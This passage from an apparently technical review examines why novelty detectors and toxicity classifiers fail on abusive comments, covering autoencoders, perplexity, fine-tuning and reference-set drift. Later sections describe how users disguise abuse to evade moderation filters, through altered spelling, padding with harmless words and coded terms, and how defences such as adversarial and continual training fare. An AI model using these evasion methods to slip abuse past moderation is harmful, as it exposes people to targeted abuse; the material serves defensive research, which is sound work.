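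The one-class autoencoder did about as well as guessing on every test set, and using 20 times as many toxic comments made almost no difference. Lübbering and colleagues explain that this happens when the two classes have correlated features. Toxic and harmless comments both consist mostly of ordinary English, so a network that learns to reconstruct one kind can also reconstruct the other.

The two-class autoencoder clearly led only on threats with little training data, where it scored 65.0 against the plain network's 50.9. With 1,000 toxic comments, MIMO had caught up, scoring 65.7 against the autoencoder's 65.2. On insults and identity hate, the two-class autoencoder led the plain network by at most about two points. F1, which also depends on the threshold each model learned, was less consistent. With 1,000 toxic comments, the plain network's F1 on threats was 48.5, while the two-class autoencoder's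 was only 38.8.

Both autoencoders treated toxic comments as the familiar class, so a comment with a low reconstruction error was classified as toxic. The team chose this approach because the models generalised better. They suggest that toxic comments share a fairly limited vocabulary and range of topics, whereas harmless comments can be about anything and are harder to compress. A harmless comment about a new hobby should have a high error and be correctly classified as harmless. But a new insult that doesn't resemble earlier abuse also has a high error, so the detector misses it.

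The successful version is in effect a supervised classifier. It is trained on labeled comments to produce low error on toxic ones and high error on harmless ones, so a lower error indicates a more toxic comment. Without the harmless comments, the method does no better than guessing, so its success comes from the labels. The autoencoder may still have helped with threats. On artificial data with two numbers per example, the plain network divided the whole space between the classes and misclassified many outliers with high confidence, while the two-class autoencoder learned more closely where each class lay.

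The threats were also less new than the design suggests. They came from the same site as the training comments and could have other labels, such as "obscene". Only 39.2% of the toxic comments in the full dataset had a single label. A model trained on milder swearing can easily recognise a threat that contains swear words. Mild toxicity was hard to recognise even though it was the kind used for training. The test therefore measures whether a model trained on mild abuse recognises severe abuse, without involving new vocabulary.

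The networks were tiny by current standards, with about 16,700 parameters each. The paper doesn't describe how the team turned comments into vectors, but the layer sizes imply about 100 numbers per comment. Current embeddings contain far more information, so the one-class autoencoder's result might not hold for them.

### Why autoencoders restore unfamiliar inputs

Most experiments on this problem use images of handwritten digits, because anyone can see whether the network has restored them. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, trained an autoencoder on every digit except 2, 3 and 5. They flagged an image if its reconstruction error was higher than that of 99% of the training images. The autoencoder distinguished letters from digits but failed to flag 83% of the unseen digits. An ordinary classifier that flagged images when its confidence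 was below 99% missed 14% of the unseen digits and 69% of the letters.

*Improving Novelty Detection using the Reconstructions of Nearest Neighbours* (Mesarcik, Ranguelova and colleagues, 2021) cites work in which an autoencoder trained only on 8s also learned to reconstruct 1s, 3s, 6s and 7s. These unseen digits passed as familiar because they consist of the same strokes as 8s. New abuse is often made of familiar parts too. "Everyone go and leave her bakery one star" contains only ordinary words in an ordinary order. Even an invented word such as "grelbin" may be split into several familiar word pieces, which a network that reconstructs tokens could have learned to copy.

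Autoencoders can also reconstruct inputs that lie beyond the training data or between two clusters of it. A ReLU network behaves linearly far from the training data, so it can fail there in the same way as the linear example. Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders on artificial points and found areas well outside the data where the error was lower than in much of the area the data occupied. Sigmoid units mostly prevent such errors far from the data because they level off for large inputs, but a network with sigmoid units still had low error in an area between two clusters.

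Networks trained on real images gave similar results. One network, trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 with only two numbers in its middle layer, reconstructed a shape that resembled none of the digits with an error of 0.014. The lowest error for any real training image was 8.47. Another network, trained on 0s and 1s, reconstructed a mixture of the two with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the real digits. The problem didn't appear in every run, and sometimes it disappeared after one round of training and returned after the next. A detector that passes its tests may therefore still give low errors to some inputs unlike its training data.

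The size of the input matters as well. Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, shows that for a network of ReLU units

‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ‖I − Γ‖ ‖x‖ + ‖B‖

where I is the identity matrix, and Γ and B describe the linear function that the network computes around x. The limit on the error shrinks with the length of x, so short vectors tend to have small errors. This is a problem for anyone who reconstructs a classifier's internal features, because classifiers tend to produce smaller features for unfamiliar inputs. When Zhou scored photographs this way, AUROC fell as low as 0.075, meaning that the unfamiliar photographs nearly always had the smaller error. Dividing the error by the length of x raised it to 0.981 on the same test. Embeddings that already have length 1 don't need this correction.

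An autoencoder also learns to restore any abuse left in a reference set of acceptable comments.

### Tighter compression

One remedy for an autoencoder that reconstructs unfamiliar inputs too well is to narrow its middle layer. Rausch and colleagues propose that with n known classes, the layer should have between log₂ n (rounded up) and n numbers. They reduced theirs from 50 numbers to seven, one for each familiar digit, and redesigned the other layers. The share of unseen digits that passed as familiar fell from 83% to 8%, while 8% of familiar digits were wrongly flagged as new. They chose the final layer sizes by experiment, so the same design could do worse on other data.

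They then compared labels instead of measuring reconstruction error. A classifier labels the image before and after restoration, and the detector flags the image if the labels differ. This caught all the unseen digits and letters but also flagged 20% of the familiar digits.

Neither step transfers easily to toxicity classification, which usually has two classes. The rule would allow only one or two numbers in the middle layer, too few for any network to reconstruct reader comments on many different subjects. Comparing labels also works less well with two classes than with seven. If the classifier wrongly labels a new insult harmless, and the autoencoder reconstructs it as a similar comment that is familiar and harmless, the two labels agree and the insult goes undetected.

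Zhou's autoencoder also compresses tightly, but it reconstructs a classifier's features instead of the image, which requires much less detail. The score combines two length-corrected reconstruction errors with the classifier's confidence. With photographs from 100 classes as the familiar data, it had an AUROC of 0.979 to 0.994 on five sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.700 to 0.933 for an earlier autoencoder method. It did worse with a second classifier that was less confident on familiar photographs. The score would therefore probably raise false alarms on familiar comments that readers disagree about, too.

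### Comparison with neighbours' reconstructions

Mesarcik and colleagues leave the autoencoder as it is and change what they compare the input with. They compress the new input to z and find its K nearest training examples among the compressed versions, z₁ to z_K. The decoder g then restores those neighbours, and the novelty score is

α · (average of |x − g(z_k)|) + (1 − α) · (average of |z − z_k|)

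where α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each part. In the linear example, the nearest neighbour of (30, 30) in the middle layer is (2, 2), which the autoencoder restores as (2, 2). The distance from (30, 30) to that reconstruction is 39.6 instead of 0. The score catches the point because the decoder only ever restores training examples.

They tested this by leaving one class out of training at a time. In one of their networks, replacing the ordinary error with one based on the neighbours' reconstructions raised AUROC from 0.778 to 0.822 on digits, but only from 0.511 to 0.513 on small colour photographs. With further changes, their best results were 0.921 on digits and 0.560 on photographs. A plain nearest-neighbour score, using features from a large pre-trained network, reached 0.791 on digits and 0.714 on photographs. They attribute their poor result on photographs to the variation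 among pictures of the same class. Two aeroplanes can differ more from each other, pixel by pixel, than one of them does from a different kind of object.

On text embeddings, the remedy might add little to an ordinary nearest-neighbour score. An autoencoder that reconstructs the reference texts well returns each neighbour almost unchanged, so |x − g(z_k)| is close to the distance from the new comment to that neighbour. The remedy would then have the same difficulty with old words used in a new sense, such as "snowflake".

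Other researchers have changed the training by adding a memory of normal examples, though Bouman and Heskes note that this can make the network much worse at reconstructing familiar data. Some instead add noise to familiar examples and train the network to return the clean version, a method related to the denoising autoencoders that can help with disguised spelling. Bouman and Heskes doubt that methods relying on distance or density in the middle layer are always reliable, because unfamiliar inputs can end up among familiar ones there.

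They recommend that builders at least search for unfamiliar inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs with low error, by decoding points from the middle layer and adjusting them to reduce the error. For comments, this search could produce embeddings that no real comment would have. A more practical check is to score a large collection of text from other sites and read the items with the lowest errors. If game chat or recipes score lower than most of the reference set, the detector is unreliable for text from a new source.

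### Tests on toxic text since 2021

Rausch and colleagues, Mesarcik and colleagues and Zhou tested their remedies only on images. A limited search found no tests of reconstruction scores on toxic comments from 2025 and 2026. Xiao and Fan's autoencoder did about as well as nearest neighbours on other kinds of text, but they used no toxicity dataset. According to their survey of earlier benchmarks, none of the detectors that Cao and colleagues ran on hateful and offensive tweets was a deep-learning method. Xiao and Fan also describe ERLA, a 2024 method for text that combines an ensemble of autoencoders with information about each text's nearest neighbours. Of these methods, it is the closest to a text version of the neighbour remedy.

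The closest recent evidence comes from a density score. In *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task*, Vaičiukynas, Danėnas and colleagues (2026) trained a one-class detector only on hateful or toxic comments, as Lübbering and colleagues had done with their one-class autoencoder. For each number in the embedding, the detector builds a histogram of that number's values across the training comments. It treats a new comment as unlike the training comments if many of the new comment's values fall in bins that hold few training comments. The team compared this detector with a classifier trained on both classes, using six embedding models. The table gives the best AUROC for each method.

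| Language | Comments | One-class detector | Two-class classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian | 12,054 | 0.689 | 0.887 |
| Russian | 163,187 | 0.890 | 0.978 |
| English | 360,493 | 0.731 | 0.859 |

The two-class classifier did better in all three languages, but the one-class detector was still clearly better than guessing, especially in Russian. A detector can therefore get some useful information from modern embeddings without harmless examples. These figures measure how well each method separates hateful comments from harmless ones in the same datasets, not how well it handles new kinds of abuse.

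Vaičiukynas and colleagues also compressed each embedding to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, which, like a linear autoencoder, keeps the directions in which the training data vary most. The two-class classifier performed almost as well after compression, but the best one-class result in English fell from 0.731 to 0.613. The discarded directions may therefore contain some of what distinguishes hateful comments, and linear reconstruction error measures how much of an embedding lies in those directions. This is only weak evidence for reconstruction scores, because compression also changes the numbers from which the detector builds its histograms, and the team didn't measure reconstruction error.

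## Why novelty scores fail on toxic language

Novelty scores often separate spam from ordinary messages, or one topic from another, but do little better than guessing on hateful and offensive comments. This can have several causes, each with a different remedy, so it helps to find out which one applies before replacing the detector.

### Toxic comments lie among ordinary ones

The clearest evidence comes from *TAD-Bench*, in which Cao and colleagues ran the same detectors on spam, fake news and abuse. In each of six labelled collections, they cut the spam, fake news or abuse to about 3% to 5% of the texts. They embedded the texts with eight models and ran eight detectors on each set of embeddings. The table gives the best AUROC among those 64 combinations, first with the detectors' default settings and then after tuning.

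| Collection | Ordinary texts | Texts to detect | Best AUROC, default | Best AUROC, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 3,432 | 146 | 0.964 | 0.967 |
| Text-message spam | 4,825 | 144 | 0.882 | 0.891 |
| COVID-19 fake news | 1,120 | 53 | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| False statements (LIAR2) | 2,068 | 62 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| Hateful tweets | 4,163 | 124 | 0.642 | 0.642 |
| Offensive tweets | 620 | 21 | 0.559 | 0.647 |

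Most combinations exceeded 0.8 on email spam. On hateful tweets, only nearest neighbours with OpenAI's three embedding models got above 0.6, even after tuning.

The figures for offensive tweets are very uncertain because they are based on only 21 tweets. By a standard formula, the 0.559 has a standard error of about 0.07, which puts it within one standard error of guessing. Cao and colleagues averaged five runs, but every run used the same 21 tweets, so averaging doesn't reduce this uncertainty. The tuned figure of 0.647, from a one-class SVM, is the best of many attempts, which makes a lucky result more likely. A builder without labelled tweets also couldn't have known which settings to pick.

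With an embedding model called stella and default settings, all eight detectors did worse than guessing on hateful tweets (AUROC below 0.5). The lowest AUROC was 0.30, which is about ten standard errors below 0.5 with 124 hateful tweets, so chance can't explain it. The detectors tended to rate hateful tweets as more typical than ordinary ones. This may be because hateful tweets resemble each other while ordinary tweets can be about anything, as Lübbering and colleagues suggested for Wikipedia comments. Reversing the scores of the worst detector would give an AUROC of 0.70, better than any result for hateful tweets in the table, but nobody could know to reverse them without labels.

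Detectors can also miss spam. On text-message spam, nearest-neighbour detection with the three OpenAI models had an AUROC of only 0.17 to 0.32. Cao and colleagues observe that spam messages form compact clusters. Their reference data included the spam, so each spam message's nearest neighbours were probably other spam. Copies of one insult during a pile-on could look familiar to a detector for the same reason.

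Xiao and Fan's benchmark shows a similar contrast between film reviews and Wikipedia articles. On IMDB reviews, the best of the 33 embeddings had an average AUROC of only 0.565 across ten detectors, and 16 averaged below 0.5. On each of the five Wikipedia tests, the best embedding averaged more than 0.9.

Novelty scores for toxic and harmless comments can overlap even when the embedding contains enough information to separate them. Suppose an embedding has 1,024 numbers, which vary independently among harmless comments with a standard deviation of 1. Toxic comments differ only in the first number, which is 3 higher on average. A classifier that used the first number alone would have an AUROC of 0.98. Squared Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared deviations of all 1,024 numbers from the harmless mean. It averages 1,024 for harmless comments, with a standard deviation of about 45, and 1,033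 for toxic ones. The difference of 9 is small compared with that standard deviation, so the AUROC is only 0.56.

To tell these cases apart, a builder needs some labelled toxic and harmless comments from the same site and period. The builder trains a simple linear classifier on half of their embeddings, then compares the AUROC of the classifier and the novelty score on the other half. If only the classifier does well, the embeddings contain the information needed to separate toxic from harmless comments, but the novelty score doesn't use it. If neither does well, the builder should try another embedding or add the surrounding conversation.

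The toxic and harmless comments should also have similar lengths. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) tested scores based on how a language model's internal representation of a text changes from layer to layer. One score's AUROC on spam fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when spam was compared only with ordinary messages of similar length. Length may therefore also explain part of the success on spam in *TAD-Bench*. On hate speech, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of only 0.644 after the same matching, so labels don't always help much.

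### A region that is hard to map

Real comments occupy only a small part of embedding space, because most points in it don't correspond to anything a person would write. Real texts of a given kind lie in a thin region called their data manifold. Nearest-neighbour, one-class and reconstruction scores all depend on how well the reference texts cover this region.

If comments differed in only 20 independent yes-or-no features, such as whether they mention football or address another reader, there would be 1,048,576 possible combinations. A reference set of 40,000 comments would have no example of at least 96% of them. In real comments, correlations between features greatly reduce the number of combinations that occur, but real comments also have far more than 20 features.

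A detector has less evidence to use when a comment is short, and an insult may be only four words long. Arora and colleagues lengthened film reviews with text from Wikipedia to make familiar examples and with text from Civil Comments to make unfamiliar ones. Perplexity separated the two groups better as the added text grew from 25 words to 200.

A comment can be abusive because of context outside its text. "Well done, genius" has the same embedding whether it congratulates a winner or mocks someone who broke the website, so a detector that scores each comment separately must give both the same score. Cao and colleagues suggest that their results were weak partly because hate speech often depends on sarcasm, cultural references or the earlier conversation.

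Where reference comments are sparse, the detector's builder has to decide how far a new comment can be from each one and still count as familiar. Suppose five reference comments lie on a line, with four thank-you notes at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and one comment about beekeeping at 2. A new insult, "thanks for nothing, grelbin", falls at 0.55, and a harmless new comment about beekeeping falls at 2.3.

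| Distance that counts as familiar | New insult, 0.25 from its nearest neighbour | New beekeeping comment, 0.3 from its nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Up to 0.27 | Accepted | Flagged |
| Up to 0.35 | Accepted | Accepted |

A novelty detector that fits its training data tightly rejects harmless comments on rare topics, such as beekeeping. Loosening the fit enough to accept those comments also lets insults through, so no single distance threshold separates the two. The one-class autoencoder that did no better than guessing on toxic comments is an extreme case of a loose fit.

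Giving each reference text its own distance, as T3 does, doesn't solve the problem here. With k = 1, the ball around the old beekeeping comment has a radius of 1.7, the distance to its nearest neighbour, so it extends from 0.3 to 3.7 and includes the insult.

More reference comments would fill some of the gaps, but they can't remove the overlap between harmful and safe text. Ganguly and colleagues prove that as the reference set grows without limit, the share of harmful texts inside at least one ball approaches 1 − α, where α is the share of harmful texts outside the region of safe text. If 10% of abusive comments lie outside that region, this measure can catch only 10% of them, however many reference comments the builder collects.

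They also prove that another of T3's measures, coverage, has a different average for harmful and safe texts even when both occupy the same region, if they are common in different parts of it. For example, suppose k = 1 and there are as many new texts as reference texts. Half of the harmful texts lie where safe text is half as common as harmful text, and the other half lie where it is one and a half times as common. Average coverage is then 0.585 for harmful texts and 0.632 for safe ones. That difference would show up between two large batches, but coverage for a single comment is either 0 or 1, so it is very weak evidence of whether that comment is harmful.

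The idea that the region of ordinary comments is hard to map is based more on geometric arguments than on experiments with comments. T3 reached an AUROC of about 0.9 with only 1,000 reference texts, which is some evidence against the idea. However, T3's safe texts were mostly requests to chatbots, which may be less varied than reader comments.

A builder can test whether the reference set is large enough by making versions of the detector with 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 reference comments. Every version should use the same distance cutoff for counting a comment as familiar, and score the same new, harmless comments. If the share flagged is still falling at 40,000, the reference set is too small. The builder should also calculate this share for each subject and community, because a low average can hide a small group whose comments are nearly all flagged.

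### When unfamiliar text is more probable

Likelihood and perplexity can also rank text in the wrong order. A language model gives common words and predictable phrases high probabilities, so simple text can have a higher likelihood than the more varied text the model was trained on. Ganguly and colleagues trace this paradox to 2019 work by Nalisnick and colleagues, which found that density models can give high likelihoods to out-of-distribution (OOD) examples.

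In a bell-shaped distribution with many dimensions, almost no samples lie near the most probable point. With 1,024 independent numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that point is the one where every number is 0. About 90% of samples lie between 30.8 and 33.2 from it, because small deviations in 1,024 directions add up. A text at the centre would be unlike any of the others, even though the density there is about 10²²² times the density at a distance of 32. Ganguly and colleagues found that the distances of 10,000 safe instructions from their mean embedding followed this pattern closely.

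A typicality test addresses the paradox by flagging text with unusually high or low likelihood. Suppose familiar comments have an average log-probability of −3.5 per token, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The figures for these four comments are invented.

| Comment | Average log-probability | Perplexity | Standard deviations from the usual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot idiot idiot idiot idiot" | −1.0 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
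| "Thank you so much for this" | −1.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| "You people are a disgrace to this town" | −3.4 | 30 | 0.2 |
| "What a complete grelbin" | −5.0 | 148 | 3.0 |

The repeated insult is the most familiar of the four by perplexity. A typicality test that flags messages more than two standard deviations from the usual value would catch the repeated insult and the new word, but it would also flag the thank-you note. It would miss the insult in ordinary words because that insult has a normal likelihood. Ganguly and colleagues add that typicality tests and likelihood ratios still struggle with many dimensions.

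Besides the repeated phrase described earlier, Arora and colleagues tested perplexity on other altered sentence pairs, treating ordinary pairs as the familiar text. The altered pairs came from challenge sets that other researchers had built to expose weaknesses in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The team also trained a simple classifier, which only counted words, on 80% of the test examples and tested it on the rest. This gives a rough idea of how well words alone separate altered pairs from ordinary ones.

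| Unfamiliar examples | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, word-counting classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Second sentence contains an opposite | 0.045 | 0.973 |
| Reasoning about numbers | 0.275 | 0.997 |
| "and true is true" added once | 0.424 | 0.998 |
| "and false is not true" added once | 0.445 | 0.999 |

In the first row, perplexity ranked the unfamiliar example as more familiar in more than 95% of comparisons. The second sentence in these pairs repeats most of the first, so a language model can predict it easily. Reader comments could have the same problem. If someone quotes a long comment and adds three abusive words, the model can predict most of the quoted words on their second appearance, and the three new words have little effect on the average.

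More accurate probability estimates wouldn't necessarily solve this. Arora and colleagues also ran a simulation in which each example had 200 features and both detectors knew the true distributions, so neither made estimation errors. When they changed only the 40 features related to the label, the detector based on classifier confidence generally did better than the one based on density. The density-based detector adds up evidence from all 200 features, including the 160 that hadn't changed.

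To check for the paradox, a builder can write artificial comments made of repeated words, stock phrases or quotations. If these get lower novelty scores than most reference comments, low scores don't reliably indicate familiar text. The builder can also compare perplexity with a word-counting classifier, as Arora and colleagues did. If the classifier does much better, simple word counts capture a distinction that perplexity doesn't.

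### What fine-tuning removes

Fine-tuning can discard features that would have marked a comment as coming from a new source. This could explain why Uppaal and colleagues detected text from other domains better without fine-tuning (*Is Fine-tuning Needed?*). *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests when and why fine-tuning hurts detection, and includes two pairs of toxicity datasets.

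Their main model was the smaller version of RoBERTa. They computed Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances from its embeddings before and after fine-tuning on the familiar data. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar texts missed when the threshold lets 95% of familiar texts through. Lower is better, and random guessing would miss 95%.

| Score | Familiar tweets, new Wikipedia comments | Familiar Wikipedia comments, new tweets | New news topics | New kinds of request |
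|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, before fine-tuning | 44.4 | 73.7 | 87.6 | 73.3 |
| Mahalanobis, after fine-tuning | 88.5 | 96.3 | 64.1 | 12.3 |
| kNN, before fine-tuning | 33.1 | 80.0 | 81.9 | 70.7 |
| kNN, after fine-tuning | 83.7 | 95.6 | 60.6 | 13.5 |
| Classifier confidence (MSP) | 89.8 | 96.3 | 85.1 | 19.1 |
| Perplexity | 94.5 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 97.4 |

In both toxicity tests, fine-tuning made it much harder to detect comments from a new source. When Wikipedia comments were the familiar text, both distance scores became no better than guessing. Perplexity did about as well as guessing in both tests, so its advantage on background shifts in film reviews doesn't seem to carry over to toxic comments.

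In the last two columns, fine-tuning had the opposite effect and helped detect topics and requests from classes absent from training. Across the four tests of this kind, Mahalanobis distance missed an average of 70.7% of unfamiliar texts before fine-tuning and 33.9% after. The general pattern also held for BERT and for a larger version of RoBERTa. A larger model didn't help, since the larger RoBERTa missed 58.7% of texts from new sources before fine-tuning, compared with 29.9% for the smaller one.

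Chen and colleagues looked for the lost features by saving the model at several points while it learned to classify short film reviews. At each point, they trained small classifiers on its embeddings to predict how long a sentence was and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As fine-tuning continued, the model classified reviews better, but its embeddings became less useful for predicting these general properties and for detecting long IMDB reviews. The long reviews averaged 230 tokens and the short ones 19. At least part of what the model lost was therefore information about length, which a builder can get by counting words.

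Protecting the original features during fine-tuning helped only partly. The most successful method was to train the output layer first and then the whole model. This reduced the share of texts missed from 81.0% to 60.3% when they came from new sources, but raised it from 33.9% to 41.6% when they belonged to unseen classes.

A simpler remedy is to combine the distances from before and after fine-tuning. For each distance, Chen and colleagues subtract the mean for familiar validation texts and divide by the standard deviation, then average the two results. Suppose a comment has a distance of 1,300 before fine-tuning, where familiar texts have a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100, and a distance of 520 afterwards, where they have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 40. The results are 3 and 0.5, which average to 1.75. On average, this method missed about 37% of texts from new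 sources and 36% of texts from unseen classes. It did worse on the toxicity tests, missing 53.4% of Wikipedia comments when tweets were familiar and 85.9% of tweets when Wikipedia comments were familiar.

Losing information about the source isn't always harmful, since a classifier may be just as accurate on text from a new source, as with the Yelp reviews. The results for unseen classes don't show that fine-tuned embeddings can detect new kinds of abuse, because the models in those tests had learned to separate several topics or requests. A toxicity classifier usually learns only two classes and may place a new kind of abuse in either one.

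A builder can test both effects by computing the same distance score, before and after fine-tuning, on a set of comments from another site and a set containing a kind of abuse left out of training. If fine-tuning improves detection on one set and worsens it on the other, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the combined score is worth trying.

### A reference set that stops in the past

A detector that works well when a platform installs it can get worse without any change to its code, because its reference set stays fixed while people adopt new words and give old ones new meanings, as the Reddit posts and German newspaper comments showed. Harmless comments with new slang or a new subject then get high novelty scores, while hateful comments that use old words in new senses may still get low ones.

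Suppose a platform receives 10,000 comments a day and sets its detector's threshold to flag 5% of them, or 500. A year later, 1,000 of the daily comments use harmless new vocabulary, and the detector flags 80% of those. It also flags 5% of the other 9,000, so the total rises to 1,250. Suppose the platform also receives 50 comments a day that use "snowflake" as an insult. If these score like any other familiar comment, the detector flags only two or three of them, even though moderators now have more than twice as many flagged comments to review.

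The embedding model can also become outdated. It learned how people use words from text written before its training cutoff, so it may represent "go and touch grass" as literal advice to go outside. Adding recent comments to the reference set doesn't change how the model represents them. Adding them can also make the problem worse, because any new insult among them becomes familiar.

A limited search found no study that measured how quickly a frozen reference set loses its value for detecting toxic language. A builder can estimate this from dated comments by comparing the share flagged in three groups:

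- Harmless comments from the same period as the reference set but not included in it.
- Recent harmless comments from the same site.
- Recent abusive comments that use old words in new senses, which moderators can collect from their removals.

If the detector flags recent harmless comments much more often than older harmless ones, new language is causing false alarms. If it flags abusive comments no more often than recent harmless ones, it isn't detecting the new senses. In that case, lowering the threshold would flag more harmless comments along with the abusive ones.

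## Detecting deliberately disguised wording

Some people disguise abuse to get it past a filter. They can change the spelling, add symbols or surround the abuse with harmless words. They can also keep the normal spelling but give everyday words a hateful meaning that insiders recognise. Altered spelling usually raises a novelty score but coded meaning usually doesn't, so a detector that catches one may miss the other.

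### Why altered spelling looks unfamiliar

A tokenizer has single tokens only for strings that were common in its training data, and it builds other strings from shorter pieces. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, gives the example of "doctor", which is one token, and the typing error "doctro", which the tokenizer splits into "doc" and "tro". Those pieces rarely occur together, so perplexity rises, and the embedding may also change.

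Adding harmless words around an insult doesn't have this effect. It can even make a comment look more familiar, because the added words dilute the insult's effect on perplexity. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered about one word in ten in a set of maths problems. Typing errors introduced new tokens equal to 8% of the original token count. Fillers such as "um" introduced only 1%, though they made the problems about as long as the typing errors did. Replacing words with others that sound the same introduced none.

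Coded terms are even harder to detect. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) defines them as ambiguous words that look neutral but carry a hateful meaning. Its examples include "Abdul", a common first name that, like "snowflake", is already in any large reference set. The paper also describes invented or respelt insults that no dictionary contains.

People also choose less conspicuous replacements than programs do. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) compared how common the original words and their replacements were in texts altered to mislead a classifier. Four automated methods tended to substitute rarer words, with an effect size (Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) of at least 0.5, compared with 0.2 for people. A score based on word rarity will therefore perform better in tests with automated substitutions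 than against real users.

### How much disguised spelling hurts a classifier

Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, measured how much less effective the classifiers of that time became when toxic comments were disguised. They altered the spelling of words associated with toxicity and repeated harmless words from the same comment. The table gives each classifier's recall on toxic comments before and after these changes.

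| Classifier | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (word counts) | 0.822 → 0.344 | 0.621 → 0.246 |
| fastText | 0.902 → 0.485 | 0.633 → 0.350 |
| ELMo | 0.887 → 0.569 | 0.596 → 0.350 |
| BERT | 0.914 → 0.597 | 0.721 → 0.342 |

Logistic regression lost more than half its recall on both datasets, and BERT lost more than half on tweets. Altered spelling caused most of the loss. On Wikipedia comments, altered spelling alone reduced BERT's recall by 33%, while added words alone reduced it by less than 4%. Ten people rated the toxicity of a sample of the comments, and their ratings of the altered and original versions did not differ significantly.

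### Repairing the representation

Kurita and colleagues' main defence was a denoising autoencoder. It learns to undo disguises, unlike the autoencoders described earlier, and its error is not used as a novelty score.

1. The team alters 70% of the words in a large collection of ordinary web text and news comments.
2. The network reads each word character by character, along with the words around it, and learns to predict the original word. The context helps when a disguised swear word is also an ordinary word, such as "duck".
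3. A toxicity classifier then uses the network's internal representation of the comment as input, combined with fastText embeddings.

If repairing the disguised wording works, a disguised insult gets nearly the same representation as the plain one, and the classifier recognises it. But this also makes the comment look more familiar, so a novelty score computed from the repaired representation would be less likely to flag the disguise.

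The autoencoder had higher recall than BERT on Wikipedia comments when only the spelling changed (0.642 against 0.608), but lower recall when the team only added words (0.810 against 0.882). With both changes, the two models had almost the same recall. The builder also has to know roughly how people alter spellings, although not which words they alter. In these tests, the autoencoder had trained on the same kinds of alteration.

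### Training on disguised comments

The more common defence is adversarial training, which adds disguised comments to the classifier's training data. In Kurita and colleagues' experiments, it raised BERT's recall on disguised Wikipedia comments from 0.604 to 0.765 but lowered its F1 on undisguised comments from 0.685 to 0.653.

Training on altered comments can make a classifier much less accurate on ordinary ones. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, mixed one altered comment into the training data for every three ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary Wikipedia comments fell from 94.9% to 88.7% for BERT and from 94.5% to 83.6% for RoBERTa. About 92% of those comments were harmless, so both models were less accurate than a model that labelled every comment harmless would be. The same training caused no such drop on ToxiGen's machine-written statements.

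Adversarial training also prepares a classifier only for the disguises it includes. *Toxicity Detection Towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (Kang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nine patterns of disguise. Five alter individual characters, two mask or abbreviate words, and two put harmless text in front of the comment. Half of the texts were toxic, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Average accuracy fell from 87.37% on the original texts to 64.73% on the disguised ones for Google's Perspective API, and from 83.57% to 62.53% for OpenAI's moderation service.

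These drops are probably larger than they would be on a real platform, because the team kept only altered texts that had already evaded a detector. The team disguised toxic and harmless texts in the same way, to stop models from treating disguise as a sign of toxicity. A novelty score that detected only disguise therefore couldn't separate toxic texts from harmless ones in this dataset. It would be more informative on a real platform, where people have little reason to disguise harmless comments.

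The team then trained a separate BERT classifier on each pattern and tested it on the other eight. The classifier trained on repeated letters got 83.9% right on that pattern and between 50% and 51% on every other. Some classifiers did generalise to unseen patterns, although Kang and colleagues conclude that such classifiers can't. The one trained on missing letters was about 80% accurate on inserted symbols, swapped letters and masked words, and training on either of the two patterns that add text worked well for the other. A builder may not need examples of every disguise if the training data include at least one from each family of similar disguises.

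When a new pattern appears, the builder can update the classifier by continual learning, which trains on new data while trying to preserve what the model learned before. Kang and colleagues' method, DynDetect, keeps a few examples of each earlier pattern and trains the model to give them nearly the same embeddings as before. After learning all nine patterns in turn, it averaged 83.3% accuracy, compared with 65.6% for ordinary training on one pattern after another and 86.4% for training on all nine at once. It still forgot some of what it had learned, and its accuracy on repeated letters, the second pattern, ended at 75.2%.

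DynDetect's lead over ordinary sequential training may be about 4 points instead of 18. *ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports 79.5% for ordinary sequential training. The dataset and order seem to be the same in both papers, since the figures for several other methods match exactly.

ContiGuard also uses a large language model to explain what each disguised comment probably means, and gives the classifier both the comment and the explanation. It averaged 86.5% after nine patterns, or 82.0% without the explanations. Running a large model on every comment takes a lot of computing power, so the team also tested a version that uses the model only during training and processes about 220 texts a second. They report that this version did well on NoisyHate, a collection of disguises written by real people. Both versions did better on NoisyHate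 when trained on only 20% to 60% of the artificial disguises. The researchers attribute this to real disguises being milder, which is another reason to think artificial tests exaggerate the problem.

### Vulnerable parts inside the classifier

Furniturewala and Zubiaga looked for the parts of a classifier that make it easy to mislead. BERT and RoBERTa each have 144 attention heads, components that determine how much each token affects the others. A program with full access to the classifier replaced words in each text until its answer changed. The researchers then switched off one head at a time. On Wikipedia comments where the replacements had worked, switching off one head raised RoBERTa's accuracy from almost 0 to 71%. Switching off two heads lowered accuracy on ordinary comments by only 0.6 points.

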